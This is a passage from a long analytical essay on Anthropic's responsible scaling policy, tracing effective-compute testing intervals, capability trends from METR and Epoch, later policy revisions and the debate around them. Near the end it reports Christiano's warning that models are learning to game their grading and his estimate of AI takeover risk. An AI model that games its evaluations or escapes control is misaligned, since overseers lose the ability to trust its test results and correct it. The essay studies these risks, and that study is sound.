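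The two definitions describe nearly the same quantity, but Davidson calculates it from what goes into training, while Anthropic works back from the finished model's performance to the compute that older methods would have needed to match it. Anthropic's method suits a company that has a real model to measure, whereas a forecaster has to estimate models that don't exist yet.

Estimating effective compute from loss requires measuring loss precisely. If loss is proportional to compute^(−0.05), as OpenAI's researchers estimated in 2020, a fourfold increase in effective compute lowers loss by 6.7 percent, and the worst-case margin of 1.5 corresponds to a fall of only 2 percent. A 1 percent error in measured loss would then change the estimate of effective compute by about 22 percent.

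A model can also improve without any change in its loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that a model's loss after the main stage of training does not depend on reinforcement learning, a later stage that teaches it to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general scale of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. If a developer measured effective compute only by this loss, it would count no increase between the two models, so the fourfold threshold would not trigger a new test, though Anthropic's quarterly tests would still apply.

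Loss does not fall at a steady pace either. Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. A schedule based on loss would require more frequent tests when loss falls faster, which is an advantage over a fixed calendar.

No known document shows that Anthropic borrowed the unit from Davidson. Anthropic's evaluation protocol links to two technical papers, OpenAI's 2020 study of scaling laws and Anthropic's own 2022 paper on abilities that appear abruptly, and neither is by Davidson. Anthropic's definition is also worded more like Hernandez and Brown's than Davidson's. This fits the explanation that the company's own researchers brought the unit with them.

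Karnofsky could have recommended the unit to Anthropic, but there is no evidence that he did. He gave feedback on Davidson's report, and he wrote in *We're Not Ready* that he had spent much of the preceding few months helping to get RSPs adopted.

### Criticism of the fourfold interval

Christiano thought the first policy was good but not sufficient. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), he wrote that it reduced risk by making important protections urgent and by making a pause more likely if Anthropic could not build them in time. Barnes basically agreed with Christiano's estimate that the threshold would very probably trigger before an irreversible catastrophe, but said this depended on the details of the tests that ARC Evals had helped draft, including the 10 percent success rate and the $1,000 budget.

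Barnes, who helped design the tests, also invited criticism of the schedule a month after Anthropic published it. She said she would be especially excited to see an argument that fourfold intervals were too large and that "we could blow past the intended capability limits". She also asked for examples of dangers that might come before the abilities the tests measured, and for ways the tests might fail to capture those abilities.

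To make that argument, a critic would need an ability that rises from almost nothing to a dangerous level within about a fourfold increase in compute. Accuracy on three-digit addition jumped from 8 to 80 percent between OpenAI's two largest GPT-3 models, which is not quite that abrupt. OpenAI trained both on the same amount of text, so the larger model took about 13 times as much compute, or nearly two fourfold intervals. Anthropic's rule requires only one success in ten attempts, so the smaller model would already have had about a 57 percent chance of passing. A sixfold buffer would probably have been enough in this case, but one harmless skill in one family of models is little evidence about dangerous skills.

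### Amodei's explanation at the summit

At the summit, Amodei said Anthropic had wanted such a policy because it was very difficult to predict when AI would acquire a specific skill, such as the ability to construct biological weapons, even though the general trend of rapid improvement was predictable. He said the threats were fairly limited at the time but would probably become very serious "at some unknown point in the near future", so developers needed to check for them often and decide in advance how to respond.

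Amodei justified the tests by the difficulty of predicting abilities, as Anthropic's researchers had in 2022. His argument does not mention takeoff or Christiano's forecast, and he did not justify the tests by an expectation that dangerous abilities would develop gradually. He said that testing at regular intervals of compute would ensure that Anthropic did not create dangerous capabilities without knowing it. Tests can do that even if an ability improves suddenly, since the next test will still find it. However, Anthropic's written policy had set the more ambitious goal of never training a model whose risks the company was not prepared to handle, which requires a warning before the ability becomes dangerous.

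Amodei compared AI to a car industry in which each new model had some chance of "spontaneously sprouting" a dangerous power, such as a rocket boost. If AI abilities appeared that suddenly, a sixfold buffer would give no warning, because the previous AI model would not have had a weaker version of the ability to detect.

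## Whether AI progress since 2023 has been continuous

If AI abilities appeared suddenly, like the rocket boost in Amodei's comparison with cars, each measure of AI progress would follow its old trend and then jump. AI Impacts measured jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate, but months are a better unit for judging a safety buffer. If AI advances as far in three months as the previous trend would have taken it in nine, it is six months ahead of schedule.

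### The length of tasks

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in a human expert's working time, that an AI agent completes at a given success rate, usually 50 percent. METR pays professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and times them. It then runs each agent six times on each task and fits a curve of this kind:

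chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *b* sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks, and *h* is the 50 percent horizon, the value of *t* at which the chance of success is one half. A five-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people five hours, but agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

From 2019 to 2025 the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. After METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at about tenfold a year, a doubling every 3.6 months. Two successive steps look like this at both rates:

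| Step | Time between releases | Months at the old rate | Months at the faster rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 (2.3 hours) to Claude Opus 4.5 (about 5 hours) | 3.5 months | 7.9 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 (about 12 hours) | 2.5 months | 8.8 | 4.6 |

The second step surprised Ajeya Cotra, who had forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she had based this forecast on Opus 4.5 and the earlier trend. The step put AI about six months ahead of the earlier trend but only two months ahead of the faster one. The previous step was nearly as large, so a steeper slope explains both better than a single jump does.

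Faster progress can still strain a testing schedule. If effective compute was growing ninefold a year under the old trend, a single release that advances by 8.8 months of that trend corresponds to a fivefold increase. That exceeds the fourfold testing interval in Anthropic's first policy and uses up most of its sixfold buffer.

These figures are uncertain. METR (2026) reported that even after the revision, the upper end of its range for Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times its best estimate, which nearly reaches the estimate for Opus 4.6. It had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. Some of that error affects both models equally, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the ranges suggest, but the method could not reliably detect a jump of a month or two. A separate series, *WeirdML Time Horizons*, fits one smooth curve from June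 2023 to February 2026. It relies on language models' estimates of how long people would take, so it offers only modest support for continuity.

METR then ran short of hard tasks. Its *Progress Report* (2026) described the expanded task set as nearly saturated by February, and since May METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evidence in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse on work that needed judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

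AI's performance on work inside AI companies also looks less dramatic than its benchmark results. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the best models' extrapolated horizon for September 2026, 26.7 hours at 80 percent success, with the companies' data on their own research tasks. His ratios imply horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Real tasks are messier and depend on context that a benchmark leaves out, so the difference in level is little evidence about continuity. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted, which is some evidence against a sudden rise in practical ability.

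### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single set of tasks saturates, so researchers also combine many. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* puts models on one scale using results from many benchmarks. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, explains that it uses item response theory, a technique for scoring people who have sat different exams. In its simplest form,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*C* − *D*)))

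where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *k* sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. Anthropic used its own version of the index in its policy evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026.

Epoch AI reported in a September 2026 data insight that the best score on the index had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. On November 11, *The Epoch Brief* reported that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released on November 9, scored 174. The previous high was 169, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At the earlier rate, a five-point gain would take 4.3 months. GPT-6 Astra was in use by September, about two months before Claude Fable 5.2 was released, so the new score came perhaps two months early.

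After a one-time jump, later models would improve at the old rate from a higher level, whereas a lasting increase in the rate would take them further and further above the old trend. One new high cannot distinguish the two, but Anthropic's version of the index helps. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on figures that Anthropic released in December, gives 169.9 for Fable 5 in June, 174.6 for Fable 5.1 in August, 177.4 for Opus 5.5 in September and 179.4 for Fable 5.2. The record-breaking Fable 5.2 made the smallest gain in the series, 2.0 points over Opus 5.5.

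METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on this index had risen 1.9 times faster since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought, without decisive evidence, that AI had probably caused much of the acceleration. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June 2024, and Anthropic's score had reached 169.9 by June 2026. If progress sped up once, in October 2025 and by a factor of 1.9, scores rose about 15 points a year before the change and 29 after it. The November record therefore looks like part of a faster trend that had already begun.

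Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to all such calculations. He argues that no scale of AI capability has equal units, so nobody can say whether a step from 169 to 174 is larger than one from 130 to 135. Converting points to months doesn't fully answer him, because the extrapolation still depends on the scale, just as the atomic bomb's lead in years depended on the curve. Measuring how long somebody else took to reach the same level, which Sempere did for the length of ships, avoids the problem. On November 17, eight days after Anthropic's release, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Fable 5.2. A company that had jumped years ahead would probably have kept its lead for longer.

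### Abilities that moved quickly

Individual benchmarks have moved much faster than the index. When FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest tier of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 percent. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised set, as QbitAI reported that month in "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" The problems were new in 2025, so there was no earlier trend for converting the gain into months of progress, and the revision makes the two scores only roughly comparable.

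Under the index formula, steady progress could produce this result. At 14 points a year, capability rises about 16 points in 14 months. With *k* near 0.4, that would raise the score from 5 to 97.6 percent, and the rise from 10 to 90 percent would take nine months. Earlier models had also, between them, solved every problem except one, which GPT-6 Astra then solved. That fits Christiano's picture of weaker predecessors better than it fits a sudden arrival.

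A developer relying on tests could still have been surprised. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, it grew 13-fold in those 14 months, less than the 16-fold growth that makes up two fourfold intervals. Anthropic's quarterly rule would have been more useful because it would have required at least four tests in the same period.

The most recent comparison for cybersecurity, Epoch AI's "Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber" (October 2026), measured how far the best models with downloadable weights trailed the leading closed ones, not how fast capabilities rose. Such a short lag would be unlikely if one company's models had leapt several years ahead, unless rivals could quickly copy whatever produced the leap. But it is weak evidence against smaller jumps, and a six-month jump would be enough to matter for a safety buffer.

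Rapid saturation also makes the tests less informative. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that companies justify releasing models partly by showing that the risk stays below some limit. A model's failure on a test can help show this, but once it passes nearly every test, the developer learns only that its level of danger is somewhere above what the hardest question can measure.

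### Compute as the unit of measurement

A schedule based on compute works only if compute tracks capability. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had been the main driver of capability growth in recent years. Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Another user, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), noted that "most" means the largest models may have used more. Kaplan still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments and synthetic data also need it.

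Some American laws impose obligations on developers once a single training run reaches 10^26 operations. Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering this threshold to 10^25, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the 10^26 threshold would miss some capable models. He also expected progress to speed up as AI did more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs did not grow much.

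A company that scheduled tests by raw compute could therefore build much stronger models without triggering a test. Effective compute was designed to avoid this. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a company trains one model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the second model. Raw compute has only tripled, which is too little to trigger a rule that requires tests after a fourfold increase, but effective compute has grown tenfold.

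The answer depends on the scale at which one compares the algorithms. If the 2026 algorithms are only 2.5 times as efficient at the older, smaller scale, multiplying by the threefold increase in compute gives 7.5 instead of 10, a difference of a factor of 1.33. In the worst case, Anthropic's original schedule left a margin of only a factor of 1.5 between a test and the danger level, so the choice of scale could use up most of that margin.

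Developers can measure a model's loss directly instead of counting operations, and OpenAI has proposed using loss for safety limits. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the company's figures for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Cotra and Denain found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. At the new rate, the loss falls by about 0.117 in nine months, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate.

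This is the largest departure from trend in any of these series, but it probably exaggerates the change in what models can do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that most of the company's progress came from later stages of training. The old trend was nearly flat, so even a modest improvement equals years of progress at the old rate. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the graph was an artifact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had used little test data. According to 机器之心, METR found no acceleration of similar size in the capability index.

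Ranking models by loss can even put them in the wrong order. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score on Anthropic's index (137 against 149). A limit based on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their index scores rose from 130 to 140.5 in eight months, almost exactly in line with the earlier trend. Kaplan added that a company could make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, because customers don't pay for low loss.

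Researchers also cannot tell from the loss which abilities to test for. Pachocki expected further transformative capabilities once OpenAI's loss reached about 0.68 to 0.70. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes his warning that he did not know what they would be and that "we may not be testing for them today". OpenAI's best internal model had a loss of 0.732 in November. At the recent rate, OpenAI's loss would reach 0.70 in two and a half months and 0.68 in four. Yudkowsky commented that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Gwern had made the same objection about perplexity after the 2021 debate.

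### The economic test

Christiano forecast that world output would double over four years before it first doubled in a single year. World output still grows by roughly 3 percent a year, or about 12 percent over four years. Neither doubling has occurred, so the forecast has not been confirmed or refuted.

Ordinary economic growth today is also weak evidence about future growth. In the earlier example, where AI output triples every year, the economy grows only 2.2 percent a year when AI makes up a tenth of a percent of output. Annual growth then takes more than four years to reach 19 percent, the rate needed for output to double in four years. The technical measures can show an acceleration much sooner, but not whether its economic effects will be gradual in Christiano's sense.

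### Progress inside the laboratories

People outside AI companies mostly see released models, which may give a misleading picture of how smooth progress is. Kaplan published figures for three unreleased models as well as the public ones. The table uses the rates of 15 and 29 points a year estimated above to compare each unreleased model with the strongest Claude model on Kaplan's list that Anthropic had released by the same month.

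| 2026 | Public score | Internal score | Gap in months at the old rate | Gap at the faster rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| August | 174.6 | 175.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| September | 177.4 | 181.8 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| November | 179.4 | 186.3 | 5.5 | 2.9 |

Anthropic's internal models improved by 10.5 points in about three months, a gain that would have taken more than eight months on the old trend or four on the new one. Its public models improved by less than half as much over the same period. Three models are too few to establish a separate trend, and Anthropic may have included them because they were notable.

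If a company stops releasing models but keeps developing them, its next release will look like a jump even if each internal model was only slightly better than the last.

AI models pose risks from theft and internal use even before release, so a responsible scaling policy has to cover a developer's internal series of models. Outsiders have had little opportunity to examine that series. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations even for people who could read it.

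Anthropic has since proposed giving outsiders more information. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides up its compute. None of these directly measures how much more capable one internal model is than the last. Under Kaplan's proposals, which come closer, independent evaluators would test unreleased models from inside the company, and staff would wait some days before using a new model for research on AI capabilities. The delay would let evaluators look for a jump in capabilities before the model could help build the next one.

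## How the policy was revised and what its authors now say

Anthropic dropped its sixfold safety buffer after thirteen months. In version 2.0 of its policy, which took effect in October 2024, it still promised new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, but it replaced the buffer with informal forecasts of how much a model's results would improve before the next round of tests. Anthropic said the science of evaluations was too immature for it to predict confidently how large a buffer it needed.

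### From fixed numbers to judgment

Anthropic also extended the maximum time between tests from three months to six, because quarterly deadlines had pushed its teams to put frequent testing ahead of good testing. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest tests three days late and that some of them had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as having it reason step by step.

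Extending the time limit had only a modest effect, because the fourfold rule would require testing at nearly the same time. Anthropic estimated that the compute used to train leading models had been growing 4.2-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 2.8-fold. Together, these increase effective compute 11.8-fold a year, so it quadruples in a little under seven months. If progress were twice as fast, the fourfold rule would require tests about every three and a half months.

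The page of the 2024 version that sets this schedule links to the paper by Davidson, Denain and colleagues on improving finished models. Anthropic's staff therefore knew some of Davidson's work by then, though the paper came out after the first policy.

A more important change shifted the burden of proof. In 2023, Anthropic used tests chosen in advance to determine whether a model had reached a threshold. From October 2024, it had to argue that a model was far enough below the threshold, and if it could not, it would treat the model as having crossed it. In a note, the company said it expected a substantial period in which it could not show that models were close to a threshold but could not rule out the danger either.

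Anthropic also downgraded autonomous replication, which Christiano had recommended as an early benchmark. If a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, the company would study it more closely but would no longer automatically require ASL-3 protections. It had decided that its original threshold did not justify them. The extra warning from a test that triggers early is of little use if the developer then decides it is too early to act.

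| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.0 (October 2024) | Versions 2.1 and 2.2 (2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When to test or report | Fourfold effective compute, or three months | Fourfold effective compute, or six months | As in 2.0 | Risk Reports every three to six months, with extra reports on significantly more capable models |
| Safety buffer | Sixfold | Informal forecasts | As in 2.0 | No set figure |
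| Later levels | Define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model | Check for ASL-4 abilities before deploying an ASL-3 model | Reconsider all thresholds at each upgrade | No fixed list of protections for future levels |
| Speed of AI progress | No threshold | Two average years of effective scaling in one | As in 2.0, now a separate threshold | Double the earlier rate of progress |

Anthropic gave up the rule for defining later levels in March 2025, less than two months before it first needed ASL-3 protections. It explained that dangerous abilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", contrary to what the original rule had assumed. A weaker rule lasted another year. In version 2.2, Anthropic still promised to describe the protections for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it.

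### ASL-3 without a proven crossing

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 without having shown that any model could help a novice build a biological weapon. Karnofsky, who had joined the company full-time that January to work on the policy, later explained that Anthropic could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Under the 2024 rule, it then had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

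The new protections included classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. That same month, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard. It reasoned that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the restrictions, and that few employees would be capable of stealing a model.

This is partly what the designers of RSPs had wanted, since the protections were in place before anyone had proved they were necessary. But Anthropic acted because it had run out of evidence that the model was safe, not because it had detected a weak form of the ability at a known distance below the dangerous level, as the original buffer required.

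### What version 3.0 gave up

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models at an acceptable level whatever its competitors did, and to stop if it could not. It withdrew that promise in version 3.0 of its policy, arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

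ARC Evals had already suggested an exception for cases where competitors were reckless in 2023, and the first two versions of Anthropic's policy each contained one. In version 3.0, Anthropic made the reasoning behind this exception the basis of the policy. Anthropic now lists the protections it plans to adopt regardless of what others do. It separately recommends stricter ones for the whole industry but does not promise to follow those alone.

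Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations. In one, it is about to build a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and its own protections are weaker than theirs. Neither covers the case that worries people most, a careless competitor close behind. Since April 2026 the policy has stated explicitly that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances but does not have to.

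Anthropic replaced the old commitments with two kinds of document. Risk Reports explain how dangerous the company thinks its models are and why it considers the risk justified. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals, and Anthropic grades its own progress on them. One goal was to be at least as good at finding ways around its own safeguards against biological and chemical weapons as all the outsiders it pays to do so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early.

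Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports on a schedule, so models could advance further between reports if AI progress speeds up. In Anthropic's example of doubled progress, effective compute grows 81-fold a year, or ninefold in six months, which is more than the original sixfold buffer. Anthropic partly addresses this by promising a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. Its own staff judge what counts as significant in both cases.

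In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz concluded that "the central principle is trust". Anthropic can change the policy's contents at any time, and he thought little in its list of thresholds and protections was likely to constrain the company in any important way. He thought the most valuable parts were the reports, the roadmap and the requirement that several people and bodies approve large advances. A developer that expects its tests to be inconclusive has some reason to replace fixed rules with published arguments, but it is then harder for outsiders to tell whether the developer has broken its word.

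### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic's main technical reason for the rewrite was a "zone of ambiguity", in which its models had clearly approached some thresholds but the company was unsure whether the models had passed them. The models did well on most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But this did not prove that the risk was high, because a person who gets good answers from a model may still fail in the laboratory. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

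This problem follows partly from the gradual progress that the policies depended on. Suppose experts know that a model becomes dangerous somewhere between one level of effective compute and ten times that level, but not where. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, models take about twelve and a half months to pass through the uncertain range. If the range covers a factor of 100, they take just over two years. A sudden hundredfold jump would take models from clearly safe to clearly dangerous in one step. Few people would dispute that the models had become dangerous, but nobody would have had time to prepare.

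For most of the time that an ability is growing slowly enough to test, a skeptic can therefore reasonably say that the latest model is only slightly better than the last one, which caused no disaster.

A gradual crossing can still be easy to prove with the right instrument, as when a thermometer shows that slowly warming water has passed 50 degrees. Anthropic had no such instrument, because its threshold concerned what a person with basic technical training could do with a model's help, while its quick tests measured what the model knew. Better tests would narrow the uncertain range, but they take time. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it increases about fivefold during a nine-month study, so by the time the results arrive, the tested model is more than one of the old testing intervals behind.

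In 2023 Christiano expected stronger signs of danger to appear before a catastrophe. The events of 2025 fit that expectation, but they fit less well with the hope that such signs would persuade people. Anthropic had planned to use each threshold crossing as evidence when it urged governments and other companies to act, but it found that its own uncertainty made "a weak external case" for action.

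### A threshold for the speed of progress

Anthropic's threshold for AI research comes closest to the takeoff models. In version 2.0, a model would reach it by fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely, or by causing "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". The company defined this acceleration as two years of average growth in effective compute within one year, using the period from early 2018 to early 2024 as its baseline:

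4.2 (training compute) × 2.8 (algorithms) × 3 (improvements after training) ≈ 35-fold a year

At 35-fold a year, effective compute grows 1,225-fold in two years, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. Anthropic took the first two factors from Epoch AI's research and called the third an informal estimate. At that rate, effective compute would cross Davidson's gap of four orders of magnitude in about 31 months. The comparison is approximate because Anthropic counted improvements after training separately and Davidson did not.

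Davidson's simulations track the same quantity, the growth of effective compute as AI takes over research. This is the closest match between a policy's text and a takeoff model, but that text dates from October 2024, so it is weak evidence about how the policy began. The first version's early guess about ASL-4 did not include a rate.

Anthropic has rewritten this threshold repeatedly. In 2025 it separated automating an entry-level researcher from accelerating AI progress. In April 2026 it specified that acceleration meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, because doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double progress. In July it excluded cases where AI helps greatly but overall progress stays constant because other sources have slowed. The company said it wanted to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and admitted that this had "proven difficult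 to operationalize".

A developer cannot measure a rate of progress by testing a single model. It has to compare several models over time, and by then the acceleration is already under way. Anthropic can avoid this delay only by relying on a forecast, which its definition of the threshold allows by covering a doubling that the company either observes or expects.

The ambiguity over biology soon extended to AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower research threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz agreed with releasing the model under ASL-3 protections but thought the company's process was "breaking down" and would not reliably give the right answer for Opus 5.

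Outside evaluators had similar difficulty. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR estimated that progress had doubled, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). If the earlier rate was ninefold a year, that range runs from 17-fold to 729-fold a year. The threshold of 81-fold lies well inside it, so even evaluators with unusual access to the company's data could not establish whether progress had doubled.

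Days later, on November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that in a report dated one day earlier, the company had written that it did not consider Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, to have met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one covered only that model, not the overall trend.

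Under version 2.2, this acceleration would have required at least ASL-4 security, which is meant to stop government-backed thieves. Under version 3.4, it commits Anthropic to outside review of any significantly redacted Risk Report covering such models, but does not automatically stop development. Amodei describes the pause in general releases that Anthropic announced on November 30 as one of several voluntary steps.

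### Karnofsky's account of the original goals

Karnofsky took significant responsibility for version 3.0, which he had been urging since early 2025. On the day of its release, he said that in 2023 he had wanted RSPs to do three things: get companies to work urgently on protections, try out practices that governments could later require, and build agreement about the risks. He said a long voluntary pause was never a core goal, but acknowledged that Anthropic had given people the impression that it was firmly committed to pausing. None of the three goals depends on a forecast of gradual progress, although the third assumes that tests would reveal the risks before a disaster did.

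He considered the first goal a partial success. Making models resistant to misuse for biological weapons had required help from many parts of the company, and he doubted that Anthropic would have done it without the policy. The effect on security was more mixed, because the focus on protecting model weights may have drawn effort away from routine improvements that guard against more kinds of attack.

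The higher levels worked badly. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the models against the most capable governments by then without slowing development drastically, perhaps for years. The research organization RAND had described the highest grade of security as currently impossible. Staff therefore knew that declaring a model over a threshold could greatly damage the company. Karnofsky did not think they had made unreasonable judgments, but he had felt pressure to find that models fell short of the thresholds.

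Karnofsky blamed the policy's design first. He thought the authors had set the required protections by working out what would make the risk low, without asking whether a company could achieve them. He was also disappointed by politics, but said the lack of interest in strict regulation was not new and had not prompted the rewrite.

He no longer expects models to cross a single line early enough for companies to avoid imposing serious risk, but late enough for a warning to persuade governments. He now expects a long interval between when a company can no longer show that its models are safe and when it can convince others that they are dangerous. He did not blame the forecast that AI would improve gradually. The problem comes more from evidence of danger emerging too gradually than from a sudden jump. He also allowed that some key risks may not emerge until AI is highly advanced, which would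 leave little chance to study them beforehand.

### The replies

Many critics objected less to the new policy than to Karnofsky's description of the old one. One recalled that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He argued that a company has not committed to pause under some condition if it can remove the condition whenever pausing looks unwise. Another considered the if-then structure the main safety argument for RSPs and said people had relied on it in making career decisions.

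Karnofsky replied that he had always expected large changes to a completely new kind of policy, and that his earlier writing had treated regulation as the goal and allowed for exceptions. The texts support him on the exceptions, but they also support the critics' reading of the basic promise. In version 2.0, Anthropic called its policy a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate protections. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organization GovAI, likewise describes the early versions as a commitment to pause if adequate protections were not ready.

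GovAI also says such frameworks served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union, which partly achieves Karnofsky's second goal. However, Karnofsky acknowledged that no government had come close to requiring specific ambitious protections or a pause. One defender of the original policy said its value had always depended on leading to such requirements, which he now considered extremely unlikely.

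Some critics thought Anthropic had helped create the political climate it complained about, and that its leaders should say publicly that a pause was possible and desirable. Others pointed to the money those leaders stood to make. The critic who had spoken to employees argued that safety advocates should have asked governments to limit training compute directly, instead of putting most of their effort into tests and conditional promises. Karnofsky answered that he had seen almost no political interest in such limits either.

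These disputes mainly concern promises, incentives and politics. Karnofsky and his critics were not arguing about the failure an opponent of gradualism might have expected, in which a dangerous ability arrives between two tests.

### Limits on pace, and Christiano's warning

Anthropic has since shifted its focus from what a single model can do to how quickly models improve. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) report that Amodei called on the industry in September to slow the improvement of AI capabilities. In October the company promised a policy framework on the pace of development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed that legislation include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement,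 though he still thought stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable.

Christiano had suggested something similar in October 2023. A speed limit could appeal even to people who doubt that progress will stay smooth by itself. But regulators would have to measure the speed, which looks hard given METR's wide range.

Christiano has become more alarmed. "'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell..." (Forbes Australia, November 2026) reports that he told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He was concerned that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

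This statement is about timing and alignment and does not imply that he now expects a jump. In 2018 he had already warned that a gradual transition might last only a few years. If models are visibly gaming their grading, that is the sort of early sign he predicted, though it also makes their test results less trustworthy.

His warning is harder to reconcile with his definition of slow takeoff. World output has grown by roughly 3 percent over the past year. To double over the four years ending in November 2029, it would have to grow by about 25 percent in each of the remaining three. If an AI took over before any such boom, Christiano's 2018 forecast would be wrong by his own economic measure, even if every model had been only slightly more capable than the one before.
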